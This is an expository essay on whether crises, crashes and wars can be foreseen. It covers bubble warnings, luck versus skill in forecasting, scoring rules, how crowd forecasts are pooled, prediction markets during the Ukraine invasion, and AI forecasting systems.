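Hank Paulson, US Treasury secretary during the crisis, believes that the cause, timing and severity of such crises are unpredictable. He is mostly right about timing. In the red zone, the chance of a crisis within one year was only 13 or 14%, so predicting one within a year of each alarm would have been wrong about six times out of seven. The economy usually looked healthy during business red zones. No country's output fell by 2% or more in the first year after one, but 40% of countries had such a fall within four years.

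Any of several events can set off a crisis in a vulnerable system. Eric Janszen, an investor on Bezemer's list, thought the global monetary system "had to come apart anyway" and that mortgage securities happened to be the immediate cause. A forecaster may see that many borrowers would fail if prices fell, without knowing which lender will fail first or when.

Runs make the timing even harder to predict, because they depend on what people expect one another to do. A bank might owe its depositors 100 and hold 10 in cash and loans worth 100, which it could sell in a hurry for only 60. It could then pay out at most 70 at short notice. With the same accounts, the bank survives if depositors expect few withdrawals, since they can safely leave their money in, and fails if they expect everyone to withdraw, since each should then rush to get paid before the money runs out. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded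 Greenspan at the Federal Reserve, described the 2008 crisis as an old-fashioned run by institutions instead of ordinary savers.

A forecast can also change the date of a crash. If everyone believes that a share index now at 100 will fall to 70 next June, nobody will pay 100 for it today, so the crash happens now instead of in June. A precise prediction of a market crash can therefore stay correct only if most investors don't believe it. But investors who believe a less certain warning may still keep their shares. A 45% chance of a 30% fall within three years is an expected loss of 13.5%, or about 4.5% a year, which they may accept if they expect large enough gains in the meantime.

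### The cost of being early

An investor can be right about a crash and still lose everything. Suppose he borrows shares and sells them for $100, hoping to buy them back for less, and has $40 of his own to cover losses. The shares first rise by 50% to $150. Replacing them would now lose him $50, more than he can cover, so his broker closes the bet. The shares then fall by 40% to $90, too late for him to profit.

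Even people who just sell can lose by being early. Home prices in the 20 large urban areas that Cheng and colleagues describe doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by a little over 30%. At the end of 2011 they were nearly 40% higher than at the start of 2000. Someone who sold a home in 2000 because they feared a bubble would have had to pay rent for years and then, even after the crash, pay more than the sale price to buy it back.

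Baker was only moderately early. He sold his Washington flat in May 2004, saying he felt like a fool holding on to it. Average prices in his neighbourhood peaked 18 months later at $551,000 and had fallen to $480,000 by January 2007.

### Warnings about AI stocks

Warnings that AI companies' shares are overpriced have so far been early or remain unresolved. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, did not peak until 6 October 2026. *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports that it had fallen by 8% by 1 November. Three weeks later Krugman wrote that prices of AI-related stocks had plunged and that the market was taking the warnings much more seriously. He said he was less confident than he had been about housing, because AI is a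 radically new technology.

Some analysts have changed their minds as evidence arrived. Asked about an AI bubble in January 2026, Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, said "not yet". By November he thought there was a 70% chance that one already existed, partly because well-informed investors were getting out of stocks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge put the chance of a bubble in September as high as 97%, though their estimates depended on the statistical method.

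Such estimates are hard to score because a 70% chance that a bubble exists doesn't imply a 70% chance that prices will fall by a certain date, and people can disagree about whether there was a bubble even after a crash. *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) describes research which finds that a correction could be severe whether or not today's prices are speculative. A forecast reported in September, that stocks would fall 21% in 2027, is much easier to check (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*).

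A fall in AI stocks would not necessarily cause a banking crisis. In the data of Greenwood and colleagues, a crisis followed within three years in 11% of cases where share prices had risen fast but firms' debts had grown at a middling rate, barely more than the 8% when both had grown at a middling rate. When both had grown fast, it was 45%. A forecaster judging the danger to banks would need to know how much companies have borrowed during the AI boom as well as how far their shares have risen.

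## Is someone who called one shock a better forecaster?

One correct call is weak evidence of skill, because many people make bold forecasts and the public remembers mainly those who turn out to be right. After the 2008 crisis, journalists sought out the few people who had predicted it and treated them as better forecasters in general. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) lists headlines of this kind, such as "He told us so" and "Dr. Doom".

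### How luck produces seers

Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, "predicted" the winners of eight football matches in a row in 2010. Gardner points out in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* that the odds of calling eight coin flips correctly are 1 in 256, and that millions of people made predictions about that World Cup. Some of them were bound to get every match right.

Skilled forecasters are hard to tell from lucky ones after one correct call. Suppose 1,000 commentators each name the one crisis out of 20 that they think will become a war. Ten are skilled and are right half the time, while the other 990 guess. About 50 guessers and five skilled commentators will name the right crisis, so only one in 11 of those who were right is skilled. If they all try again the next year, two or three people from each group will have been right twice, so someone with two hits is as likely to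 be skilled as lucky.

People who correctly predicted a shock may not know whether they were skilled or lucky. In experiments described by Chicago Booth, people who happened to guess random events correctly tended to credit their own skill, and then made riskier bets. They also believed they could teach others to repeat their success.

A famous correct prediction can look different next to the forecaster's other predictions. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the cartoonist Scott Adams often says wild things with great confidence and some of them happen, though he looks like the smartest person in the world if you consider only the 2016 US election.

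### Denrell and Fang's test

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who teach at business schools, argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

Denrell and Fang tested this on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation, which the Wall Street Journal published between mid-2002 and mid-2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. If the average inflation forecast was 2%, for example, anything above 2.4% or below 1.6% was extreme. For each economist, they measured the average error and how often the economist had made a similarly extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme. The correlation between the two was 0.53, according to a hostile review on the website Daily Speculations. Economists who foresaw more of the extreme outcomes therefore tended to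 be less accurate overall, though there were many exceptions.

The economist who correctly predicted the most surprises, six, had the worst record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others, Denrell told the Harvard Business Review in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation in the last period. He credited a visit to a Californian clothing maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. The economists who ranked highest were cautious and made unsurprising forecasts, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

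Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. Suppose inflation is usually near 3%, and half the variation in an economist's indicators is noise. When the indicators point to 5%, her best forecast is 4%, halfway back to normal. A colleague who takes them at face value forecasts 5%, and over many years his average squared error will be twice hers. But in a year when inflation jumps to 5.5%, the indicators will on average point to 5.5% too. His forecast will then average 5.5% and hers 4.25%, so he is more likely to win an award for forecaster of the year.

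Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2. One forecaster made the best use of the available information. A second, deliberately bad forecaster added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. The bad forecaster's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the good one. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecaster's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12, so people who check forecasts only after a disaster would choose the wrong forecaster.

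The reviewer on Daily Speculations objected that three years of data is too little and that the measure was statistically bound to produce this result. The second complaint is partly right, because anyone whose forecasts are often far from the average will predict more surprises and also make larger errors in ordinary times. But that is the effect Denrell and Fang were trying to demonstrate. The short period is a more serious problem, because all the economists faced the same few surprises and a different three years might have favoured different people. Average errors can also depend heavily on one or two huge misses. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows that experts' errors include outliers so extreme that the average may never stabilise, however many forecasts one collects.

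Denrell goes too far when he says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be luck than skill. In the example of the 1,000 commentators, skill and luck were equally likely after two hits, and a third hit would have made skill about ten times as likely as luck. Whether repeated hits reflect skill depends on how many people are guessing and how common skill is, and we can't learn either for wars or pandemics from three years of inflation forecasts.

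### Twenty crises and one war

Suppose three analysts estimate the chance of war in each of 20 crises, and one crisis ends in war. Ann always says 65%. Ben always says 5%, which is the base rate. Clara can partly tell the crises apart. She gives 40% to two of them, including the one that ends in war, and 1% to the other 18.

| Analyst | Forecast for the crisis that became a war | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
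|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 65% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| Ben | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Clara | 40% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Lower is better for both scores. Ann's Brier score is (0.35² + 19 × 0.65²) ÷ 20, so nearly all of her penalty comes from the 19 forgotten crises that didn't lead to war. She is the only forecaster who called the war likely, but her overall record is by far the worst.

Clara is the best forecaster of the three, though she never gave a war more than a 50% chance. Her Brier score is 45% lower than Ben's and her logarithmic score is 60% lower. The Brier difference is only 0.02 points because both have penalties near zero on the quiet crises. When events are rare, a small difference in average scores can therefore hide a valuable skill.

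Twenty crises are enough to show that Ann is a poor forecaster, but too few to show whether Ben or Clara is better. If the war had broken out in one of the 18 crises that Clara rated at 1%, her scores would have been 0.07 and 0.29, both worse than Ben's.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. Among the crises to which Ann gave a 65% chance of war, one in 20 led to war.

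### When a poor forecaster is worth listening to

Average scores take no account of what mistakes cost. If preparing for a war costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* if the war came, preparation pays on average when the chance of war, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, a government should prepare whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%, so an analyst who raises many false alarms might still be worth following. The table shows what the 20 crises would cost a government that followed each analyst, depending on when it acts.

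| Analyst | Government prepares above 2% | Government prepares only above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 |
| Clara | 2 | 50 |

Ann saves money for a government that waits until war is likely, because her exaggeration offsets its excessive caution. But a government that acts at 2% gains nothing from her, since Ben's steady 5% would also lead it to prepare every time. It would do far better with Clara. If preparation could avoid a loss of only 10, the right threshold would be 10%, and following Ann would cost 20, twice as much as never preparing.

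This defence of bold warners also assumes that governments will keep paying for false alarms, which Grabo and Kent both doubted.

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues Lu and Mellers distinguish between improving forecasts and choosing when to raise the alarm. By their rough figures, to catch 84% of events, ordinary forecasters would have to raise false alarms in 67% of the cases where nothing happens, and better forecasters in 50%. To catch 99% of events, the rates would be 96% and 90%. Even the better forecasters would therefore be warning nearly all the time if they insisted on missing almost nothing. How many false alarms to accept is a value judgment for policymakers.

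Tetlock and colleagues were replying to Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors, who think preparing for ruinous events matters more than winning forecasting contests. Tetlock's group answers that no society can prepare for every threat, so choosing among them requires judging their probability, even if nobody states it. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. By the formula above, every precaution costing between 1% and 10% of the loss it would avoid would have become worthwhile. But they concede that nobody had tested whether the methods that improve forecasts of ordinary events also work for very rare ones.

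### Tetlock's long study of experts

Tetlock had earlier run the best-known test of political experts, which he published as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Over roughly two decades, 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others made about 28,000 forecasts for him. A typical question had three possible answers, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same, and the experts gave each answer a probability. A review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, gives the total as 82,361, probably because it counts each of those probabilities as a separate forecast.

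The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Formal statistical models did best. The Cleveland Fed's *Mirror, Mirror, Who's the Best Forecaster of Them All* (2007) reports that 53% of the economists it examined forecast growth less accurately than a rule that repeated the previous year's figure, and 41% failed to beat that rule for inflation.

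Losing to such a rule doesn't show that experts are bad at foreseeing sudden events, since the rule misses all of them. The experts' mistakes when they were confident are stronger evidence. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock is too hard on the experts, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. One reason to agree is that the question writer has already removed the silly answers, which helps a random guesser a lot. Tetlock himself warns against using his book to dismiss experts, and in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* he says it would be dangerous to ignore them completely.

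### Foxes and hedgehogs

Accuracy depended on forecasters' style of thinking, and little on their political views, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock called the two styles foxes and hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek poet's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one grand theory to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes combined several explanations and expressed more doubt. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, while the hedgehogs did worse than both.

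The two groups also responded differently to being wrong. Foxes changed their estimates by 59% of the amount that Bayes's theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%, according to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*. If new evidence should move a forecaster from 20% to 70%, a typical fox would move to about 50% and a typical hedgehog to about 30%. This difference matters for abrupt events because the best evidence often arrives in the last weeks before they happen.

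Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, credits hedgehogs with foreseeing civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of internet shares. But they also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones share index of 36,000 when none of these was close. According to a New Yorker article quoted in Cochrane (2014), experts who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania. Someone who believed that the end of Communist rule would release old ethnic hatreds could have predicted all three and been right only about Yugoslavia.

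Regional experts can have the same problem. Tetlock was asked in 2007 who had been most accurate about the Iraq War, and he named the regional experts, who had opposed the invasion. By then, those experts were predicting that Iraq would split into Kurdish, Shia and Sunni areas, but it is still one state.

The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He thinks they are better at conditional forecasts, which state what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would end in stagnation with rising prices. Tetlock considers the idea worth testing but doubts it. Experts in his study often escaped blame for failed forecasts by insisting that their conditions had not been met. Friedman's forecast is also only one example, and a success that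 people remember.

### Why experts stay with the consensus or leave it

Being wrong alone is worse for a career than being wrong with everyone else. Suppose an official gains 5 points of reputation if she warns of a war and it comes, and loses 5 if it doesn't. If she keeps quiet and war comes, she loses only 1, because her colleagues missed it too. Warning is then better for her reputation only if she thinks the chance of war is above about 45%, even though her country, in the earlier example, should have started preparing at 2%.

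Specialists who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine had prominent colleagues who agreed with them. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* names the directors of two university centres on the region. A regional expert may also need visas and interviews from the government she would be accusing of planning a war. These pressures can produce a consensus even among people who privately doubt it, so ten experts who agree may not provide ten independent judgments.

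Competition pushes other forecasters the opposite way. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* describes a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which forecasters competing to beat their rivals rationally state more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose 100 forecasters all think the chance of a crash is 30%, and only the winner gets attention. Someone who says 30% ties with everybody else, but if she says 90%, she has a 30% chance of beating them all. An unknown newsletter writer has little reputation to lose and may take that gamble, while the head of a research institute probably won't.

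Courts can also punish experts for failing to warn the public. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The scientists won their case in Italy's Supreme Court in 2015, but by then other scientists had seen that a missed warning could lead to a prison sentence.

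Many people avoid this choice by never saying anything that others can score. Gardner and Tetlock argue that famous commentators have little to gain from a forecasting contest because they would probably do no better than their own readers. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part. Robin Hanson tried to sell companies internal betting markets on their own projects. He found that managers accepted that the forecasts were cheap and accurate but usually didn't want them. He suspects they don't want a record showing that respected colleagues had doubted a project that later failed.

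### What to ask someone who foresaw a shock

- What exactly did you forecast, and where was it published at the time?
- What else did you forecast with the same confidence, and how much of it happened?
- Would your reasoning also have predicted a shock in earlier years, when none came?
- How would "nothing will change" have scored on the same questions?
- How many other people were making equally bold forecasts?

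The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who also replied to Gardner and Tetlock, says he told an investment group's committee on 5 May 2010 that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, faced replacement within a year, most likely by the Muslim Brotherhood. He had used selectorate theory, which Tuncdogan later applied to Putin. Mubarak fell in February 2011, but the army took over first, and the Brotherhood's candidate became president only in 2012.

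The forecast was dated and specific but private. Unlike most people with a famous hit, Bueno de Mesquita also points to a long list of published predictions, and he says assessments of large samples found his kind of method right about 90% of the time. Hanson objected that Bueno de Mesquita had not competed in an open contest against a wide range of foxes. The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a forecast of no change would have been right.

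## Do forecasting crowds and markets see sudden events coming?

Pooling many people's forecasts avoids having to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. This works well on ordinary questions but helps much less when most forecasters make the same mistake, as many did about Ukraine and COVID-19.

### How to pool five forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance that a country will invade its neighbour this spring at 5%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The 5% forecast was made six weeks ago, before troops reached the border, and the person who says 70% has the best record.

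| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 53% |
| Median (the middle forecast) | 60% |
| Mean without the old forecast | 65% |
| The same, with the best forecaster counted twice | 66% |
| The same, then pushed away from 50% | 74% |

The old forecast lowers the mean by 12 points but the median by only five, which is one reason platforms often use medians.

Forecasters call the last step extremizing. It turns the probability into odds, raises the odds to a power and turns them back into a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports that a power of 1.55 worked best on data from Metaculus. Here 66% is odds of 1.94 to 1, and raising 1.94 to the power of 1.55 gives odds of 2.80 to 1, or 74%.

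Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each learns a different fact that is twice as likely to come up if an invasion is planned. Each then says 67%, but someone who knew both facts would say 80%, so their average is too cautious. If they had both learned the same fact, 67% would be right. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one way of averaging, that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt when some forecasters have more information than others. Teams of superforecasters need little or no extremizing, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), because their forecasts have largely converged.

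Extremizing, or pushing forecasts away from 50%, can move forecasts of rare events in the wrong direction. If the two people start at 10% and each learns a different fact that is three times as likely if there is a plan, each will say 25%. Someone who knew both facts would say 50%, but extremizing would lower the 25% to 15%. The contest described in Astral Codex Ten avoided this problem by pushing forecasts away from a starting estimate that everyone had seen.

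### What the Good Judgment Project did

In 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a tournament in which five research programmes competed to forecast world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which included more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

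The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament. Its best method of pooling forecasts beat the other teams by 40% and beat the simple average of a control group, whose members were untrained and worked alone, by 60%. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, such percentages seem to refer to Brier scores (lower is better), so a 40% lead could mean a score of 0.12 against a rival's 0.20.

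The project randomly assigned people to different working conditions to estimate what improved accuracy. Better statistical pooling of forecasts improved it by about 35%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work in teams or markets each added about 10%. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the next year, which is good evidence that they were skilled and not just lucky.

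The winning method was also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because a question open for 100 days counts 100 times, and always predicting "no change" would also do well if most questions ended that way.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

People often say that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. The claim goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, which relied on a participant in the forecasting project. Nobody has published data that would confirm it.

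The closest evidence is a paper by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with a pool of Good Judgment forecasters on 139 shared questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The pool was 34.7% more accurate, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the company Good Judgment, acknowledge that it mixed regular forecasters with superforecasters. They add that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote. Even a 2017 article by the project's own researchers described the result as a win for superforecasters.

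The two groups also pooled their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment method took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, relevant expertise and suitable psychological profiles, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts used a market with few traders. Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) notes that Good Judgment's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they used a market, and that a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% difference therefore seems to come from the pooling method.

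We can't learn much about specialists from the comparison either, because the analysts chose which questions to answer and may have answered some outside their fields. One commenter on Arb's review suggested that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

### Accurate on average

A study published in October 2026 examined about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Its main finding, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), was that events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. But the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections, according to the Israeli science website Hayadan (2026). *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also warns that combining subjects can hide large differences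 in calibration between them.

So in conflicts, the crowd usually erred by expecting too much to happen. This doesn't mean it foresaw the wars that did happen. Even perfect calibration wouldn't show that, because forecasters can achieve it by always giving the base rate.

Sudden events also make forecasts hard to score, because questions about them can close early. Suppose a platform asks about 100 possible coups before 2030, and forecasters correctly give each a 20% chance. By 2026, ten coups have happened and those questions have closed, while the other 90 are still open. Anyone who scores only the closed questions will find that "20%" events happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found a visible effect of this kind among 2,018 Metaculus events, although only 35 had closed before a scheduled date that was still in the future.

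Early closing can even reward dishonest forecasts, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The platform averages each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days the question is open. Someone who says *x* in the first half and 0% in the second has an expected penalty of

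0.6(1 − *x*)² + 0.4(*x*² ÷ 2)

If the event doesn't happen, the second half adds days with no penalty, which halves the average penalty for having said *x*. The best answer is therefore 75%, which has an expected penalty of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for the honest 60%. Arb notes that the Good Judgment pool's scoring rule had this flaw and the analysts' market did not.

### When everyone makes the same assumption

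Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If each forecaster's typical error is *s* and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of an average of *n* forecasts is

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If each forecaster is typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by only 2 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically off by 14 points, and adding a million more forecasters hardly helps.

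Many forecasters thought Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine because an invasion made too little sense. Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he had reasoned this way, as had good forecasters he knew. On Kyiv, he mostly accepted the experts' consensus because he had little knowledge of his own to check it against. A crowd that relies on the same few military analysts will repeat their mistakes.

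Seeing the crowd's forecast can make the problem worse. Clay Graubard, who forecast the invasion early, said in the same interview that it is hard to say 80% when Metaculus is at 10%, because the crowd is usually right. Each forecaster who moves towards the crowd removes some of the independent evidence that made its average useful.

### Why Metaculus was slow on Kyiv

Metaculus's estimate of the chance that Kyiv would fall by April 2022 dropped almost daily, from 69% on 28 February to 14% on 14 March. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) asked why forecasters who saw this steady decline didn't lower their estimates at once.

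Old forecasts may have been one reason the crowd was slow. Suppose 100 people say 80% on the first day of a war, then forget about the question. Each day after that, ten new people say 10%. After ten days the average is still 45%, although everyone who is paying attention says 10%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this lag but doesn't remove it. De Neufville blamed the slowness partly on the fact that many volunteer forecasters have full-time jobs and children.

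But old forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because prices on Polymarket, a real-money market, drifted similarly, and a market price doesn't average in old opinions. Forecasters may also have reacted too little to each day's news. In the IARPA tournament, Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters both overreacted and underreacted, but underreaction was the bigger problem.

A reader of the blog pointed out that when a question has a deadline, its probability should fall every day that nothing happens, because less time remains. This explains some of the drop. If the 69% risk had been spread evenly over the 32 days to 1 April, it would have been about 48% by 14 March. The rest of the fall, from 48% to 14%, must have come from news about the fighting or from forecasters catching up with it.

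### One bettor with too much money

On the eve of the invasion, the betting site Insight Prediction gave it a 78% chance, while Metaculus was near 90%. In a blog post quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Insight Prediction's founder, Douglas Campbell, later attributed the lower figure to one very large bettor who had bought the vast majority of the "No" shares. Although nearly $400,000 had been traded, the market had only a handful of other traders to move the price back.

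Campbell also blamed himself for holding too many "No" shares and for not moving the price when he could have. He wrote that others had made money by betting on an invasion but had bet too little, so someone who made $20,000 had missed a chance to make $200,000.

In a simple model where each trader bets to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. Suppose 20 traders with $500 each think an invasion is 95% likely, and one with $5,000 thinks it is 44% likely. The price will be 78%, although 20 of the 21 traders are almost sure.

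Skilled bettors were using Insight Prediction, including the forecasting team Samotsvety, which reached fourth place on the site's leaderboard with a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. Such wins should eventually move money from poor forecasters to good ones, but that takes time, and Insight was new and had few questions. A few weeks into the war, Insight's odds still differed from those on Metaculus. Russian troops had a 52% chance of entering Kyiv on Insight, against 92% on Metaculus for an almost identical question.

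### Questions nobody asked

A platform has forecasts only for questions someone has written, and people usually write questions after something has drawn their attention. So it may have no forecast for an unfamiliar danger until others have noticed it. Metaculus opened its first question on the number of coronavirus infections on 19 January 2020, almost three weeks after the first public alerts.

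People can also focus so much on one question that they neglect the next. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer from 80,000 Hours, recalled that in early 2022 the debate was so focused on whether Russia would invade that people gave little thought to how the war would go. Even when someone has asked the right question, forecasters may overlook the possibility that matters. Graubard and a colleague badly misjudged the spread of the alpha variant of COVID-19 in the United States because they hadn't considered that another variant might compete with it.

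### Crowds and specialists on the same questions

Few studies have given crowds and specialists the same questions. Arb found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally in the best of these studies. In the only study that compared a pool of forecasters with a pool of experts, which is unpublished, the forecasters led by about 3%. In a larger comparison since then, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, asked 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 about long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

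Comparing crowds with written intelligence reports is harder. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the analysts' market was more accurate than the intelligence community's reports. But the reports mostly described chances in words, so five outside analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the result was inconclusive. The readers' average Brier scores for the same reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who were better forecasters drew more accurate forecasts from them. The reports' scores may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

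In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, brought both kinds of people together to forecast nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants who included skilled forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, and each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to the next:

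1. 100 more deaths
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
4. The United States uses one
5. The adversary uses one against a US state

Their estimates varied enormously. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest chances of a nuclear strike on a US state differed by a factor of 10²⁰. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the chances of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance ends up at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% ends up at 1 in 10 billion.

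The researchers found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates. They couldn't test who was more accurate, because the crises were invented. The participants disagreed so much that how their estimates were combined could matter more than who was chosen to give them. If five forecasters give 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, their median is 0.1% and their mean is 2.2%, about 22 times the median.

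A pooled estimate can hide such disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters assembled by Samotsvety estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the following month. Their pooled estimate was 24 in a million, but Carnegie notes that the individual estimates spanned seven orders of magnitude.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems have caught up with very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The best, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and pools forecasts from several models. It was slightly ahead of the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely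 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race against a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a limitation. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that the test leaves out teamwork and updating on news, both of which matter before a sudden event.

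Metaculus compares humans and AI systems on new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A team of all 274 bots did worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead over the team of best bots had been 20 points. De Neufville, who doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best humans, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that August. He has worked with a company that builds forecasting bots.

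These results don't show that AI systems foresee sudden events, because none of them includes a separate score for such events. On platform questions, ForecastBench also gives entrants the current crowd forecast or market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 entrants, human or AI, reliably beat that forecast or price. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the crowd, but it will then miss the sudden events that the crowd misses.

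AI systems could still fix some of the crowd's weaknesses. They can update their forecasts every hour, which would keep them current, and can answer thousands of questions that no platform has posted. But they rely on the same public evidence as everyone else, and Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is unclear how well they forecast unusual questions.

### Markets that knew too much

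Some markets have moved before a surprise, apparently because traders had inside knowledge. In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, the Polymarket price for the winner, María Corina Machado, jumped from under 4% to around 70%. Shortly before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a new Polymarket account bet a little over $30,000 that he would lose power, and it made about $400,000.

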